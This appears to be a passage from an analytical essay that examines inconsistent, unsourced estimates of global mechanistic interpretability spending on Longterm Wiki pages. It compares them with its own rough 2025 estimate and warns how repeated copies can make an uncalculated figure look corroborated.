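A few published figures are presented as global totals. A February 2026 copy of a Longterm Wiki page gives two of them. Its summary puts annual global investment in mechanistic interpretability at $75 million to $150 million, while a table further down gives $50 million to $100 million.

Neither range comes with a calculation. The evidence listed beside the lower one is Goodfire's $50 million Series A, which is one company's capital, not annual spending. The higher range shares a bullet point with *MIT Technology Review*'s naming of the field as a breakthrough technology for 2026, so a reader could easily mistake the magazine for the source of the dollar figure.

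Other copies of the page differ from both. *Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2026, gives an estimate of $10 million to $100 million. The page data in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, last updated on 29 January, has "$100M+ annual investment across major labs". That text is in a field called "llmSummary", so a language model presumably wrote it. It turns the top of one range into a minimum and attributes to the labs spending that the other versions attribute to the whole world.

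The page doesn't show how the $50 million to $100 million range was calculated. It could be Anthropic's 2024 estimate of perhaps 50 full-time positions multiplied by $1 million to $2 million each, but 100 people at $500,000 to $1 million each would give the same range.

Another page on Longterm Wiki gives a headcount that doesn't help, about 50 full-time equivalents worldwide in 2025, up from about 20 before 2024. Its listed sources are Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on finding features in their models, and Gemma Scope, which are technical works rather than employment surveys. The 50 may be Anthropic's estimate from a year earlier. Dividing $75 million to $150 million by 50 would give an average of $1.5 million to $3 million per researcher in 2025, which is hard to believe unless it includes a great deal of computing or stock.

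The wiki also gives inconsistent estimates of how much researchers understand of what happens inside frontier models. The estimate is 8% to 12% on the page with the headcount, but less than 5% in the copies from January and February.

People may come to trust an unsourced figure simply because they keep finding it. Someone who searches for global spending on interpretability may see $50 million to $100 million on one page, $75 million to $150 million on another and $100 million or more on a third. All three pages are versions of one wiki's text, but they look like separate estimates that roughly agree because they have different web addresses and the numbers overlap. If a newsletter quoted the $100 million, a later editor of the wiki could cite the newsletter as the source for a number that nobody had calculated.

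Two estimates that agree support each other if they used different data, for example if one started from payrolls and the other from tax filings. The second adds no evidence if both copied the same sentence.

The wiki's figures date from early 2026, so they are more comparable with 2025 than with 2026. The method used here gives about $55 million for 2025: $35 million at labs, $13 million at startups and $8 million from philanthropy, before rounding. That total is within the $50 million to $100 million range and below the $75 million to $150 million range. Assuming a somewhat larger Anthropic team or counting a share of its stock pay would put the total within both, so the estimate isn't good evidence for the first range over the second.

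The wiki's ranges are also far too narrow. In both ranges on the February page, the upper end is only twice the lower end. For 2026, the low estimates for the three sources add up to $34 million and the high estimates to $375 million, an elevenfold difference even without counting governments and universities.
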